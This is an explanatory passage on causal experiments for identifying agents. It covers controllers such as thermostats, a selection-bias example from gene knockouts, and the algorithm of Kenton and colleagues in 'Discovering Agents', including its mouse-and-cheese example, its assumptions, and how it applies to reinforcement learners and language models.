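Showing that a disturbance affects a controlled variable takes two experiments, one with the controller running and one with its output held fixed. Kennaway remarks that for some controllers, paradoxically, a lack of correlation between the variable an experimenter sets and the one they observe suggests a causal connection. In Kennaway's equations, suppose someone suddenly raises the disturbance D by 1, for example by letting warm air into the room. The temperature P jumps by 1, but within 0.05 seconds less than 1% of the change remains,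 and the heating O has fallen by almost 1. A researcher who watches only P with a slow thermometer will conclude that warm air has no effect on the room's temperature. One who also watches O will see that something is compensating. If the researcher repeats the disturbance with the heating fixed, P rises by 1 and stays there, which shows that D affects P.

In Kennaway's model, holding the regulated variable P one unit above the reference makes the heating O fall by 100 units per second for as long as the experiment lasts. This shows that P influences O, but reveals little about how the controller normally behaves. Weinberger makes a similar point about the steam-engine governor, which could not match the supply of steam to the load if somebody fixed the engine's speed. Weinberger also points out that organisms let quantities such as body temperature vary to meet changing needs for energy,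 so researchers should look for a response that is much smaller than the disturbance but not necessarily zero.

Selection can survive an intervention, as it did when knocking out gene A seemed to show that A suppresses B and C. The false result came from comparing percentages among the cells that reached the assay. The numbers of cells give a different picture. For every 100 cells at the start:

| Experiment | Cells that reach the assay | With B on | With C on |
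|---|---|---|---|
| A switched on in every cell | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A knocked out in every cell | 50 | 50 | 41 |

If A suppressed B, knocking out A would increase the number of cells with B on, but that number doesn't change. The number with C on does fall, because nine of the cells that failed to grow had C on. A laboratory that counts its cells before and after growth can therefore often detect the bias. If it can measure the cells' activity without destroying them, it could also knock out A after the cells have grown and measure them again, so that the knockout can't affect which cells are in the sample.

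For systems out of equilibrium, conditioning on a blanket's present state or on its complete history can fail, depending on the direction of the arrows. Holding the blanket variables constant for long enough that earlier influences die out solves both problems. A constant blanket can't pass on a common influence. Fixing a variable also removes the arrows into it, so it doesn't make its causes dependent as conditioning on a collider does. If the inside and the outside still depend on each other, they must influence each other by another route or share a cause that isn't in the blanket.

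This tests the wiring directly, at any distance from equilibrium. But an animal can't feed itself or avoid danger while researchers hold its senses and muscles fixed, and the method can only test a division that somebody has already proposed.

### Finding agents by changing the consequences of their actions

All these experiments reveal what influences what. They work equally well on things that aren't agents, such as rocks, so they can't show which of the boundaries belong to agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment for that purpose. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do given what it observes, if its actions had different effects.

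A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will usually change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The rock's behaviour may be ideal for stopping the water, but only by accident, so a test that looks only at what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slips the other way. The cheese is in either the left or the right square:

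| Chance that the mouse goes where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | left |

The mouse is an agent if it changes its choice when the experimenter changes the ice or moves the cheese. The mouse has to know about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new conditions for many rounds to let it learn. A change in a single round, which the mouse can't anticipate, tests only the ordinary causal links.

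To turn this into an algorithm, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how it depends on its parents. The mechanism of the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of its choice is its policy. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and vary one. If the second variable's distribution changes, draw an arrow.
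2. Among the arrows between mechanisms, find those that show what a system wants for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D qualifies if it remains when U no longer affects anything else, and disappears when D no longer affects anything.
3. Label D as a decision and U as a goal.
4. Assign decisions and goals that these arrows connect to the same agent.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy qualifies, but the arrow from the ice doesn't, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position had no effect on getting the cheese.

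Step 1 doesn't require faithfulness. It finds parity rules by holding the other variables fixed, and cancelling influences by testing each link separately. It also works in systems with loops. Once the algorithm has identified a decision, the variables with arrows into it are the sensors, which the agent can observe, and the variables it points to are the effectors, which the agent acts on directly. Independence tests on snapshots couldn't separate these two groups. Co-parents such as the wind are in neither.

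This method can require a very large number of experiments. With 20 yes-or-no variables, step 1 involves about 10 million settings, not counting any mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient procedures exist, though these usually need additional assumptions. They suggest their approach suits software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

They prove that the algorithm returns the correct answer under five assumptions:

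1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from those of other agents.
2. After every change, each agent does what is best for its goals, given what the others do.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always chooses among them in the same way.
4. Only decisions adapt in the way that step 2 looks for.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

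The second assumption excludes agents that learn slowly or make mistakes. If a change is too small to affect a real animal's behaviour, the algorithm could miss what the animal cares about. The fourth, that only agents respond to the consequences of their behaviour, comes close to assuming what the test is supposed to show. Without these assumptions, the algorithm can still detect an agent that adapts, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it may also produce false positives.

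### Does the thermostat count?

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. In Kennaway's model, the controller would keep pushing in the wrong direction, and its error would double every 0.007 seconds. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

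Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, in the same way. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy. They generally don't count the trained policy as one, because it no longer changes. This conclusion fits less well with systems, such as large language models, that can read a description of new circumstances and act on it without further training. They count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed, and the same reasoning would apply to those systems.

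Including the creation process makes the agent's boundary harder to find. The thermostat's boundary would have to enclose its designers, and an animal's might have to enclose the natural selection that shaped its reflexes. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) avoids this by ignoring how a system came about. Its criterion is whether a machine's internal states could consistently represent beliefs and choices in some decision problem where the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. A thermostat could meet this criterion on its own. But the interpretation needn't match the machine's actual surroundings, and even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its internal states influence the outside world. The criterion can therefore attribute actions to something that can't act, an error that an experiment testing the consequences of those supposed actions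 would expose.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Some reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. If the variables include the critic's predictions, the algorithm finds two agents: an actor whose goal is a high predicted reward and a critic whose goal is accurate prediction. If the variables include only the action, the resulting state and the reward, it finds one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, at different levels of detail.
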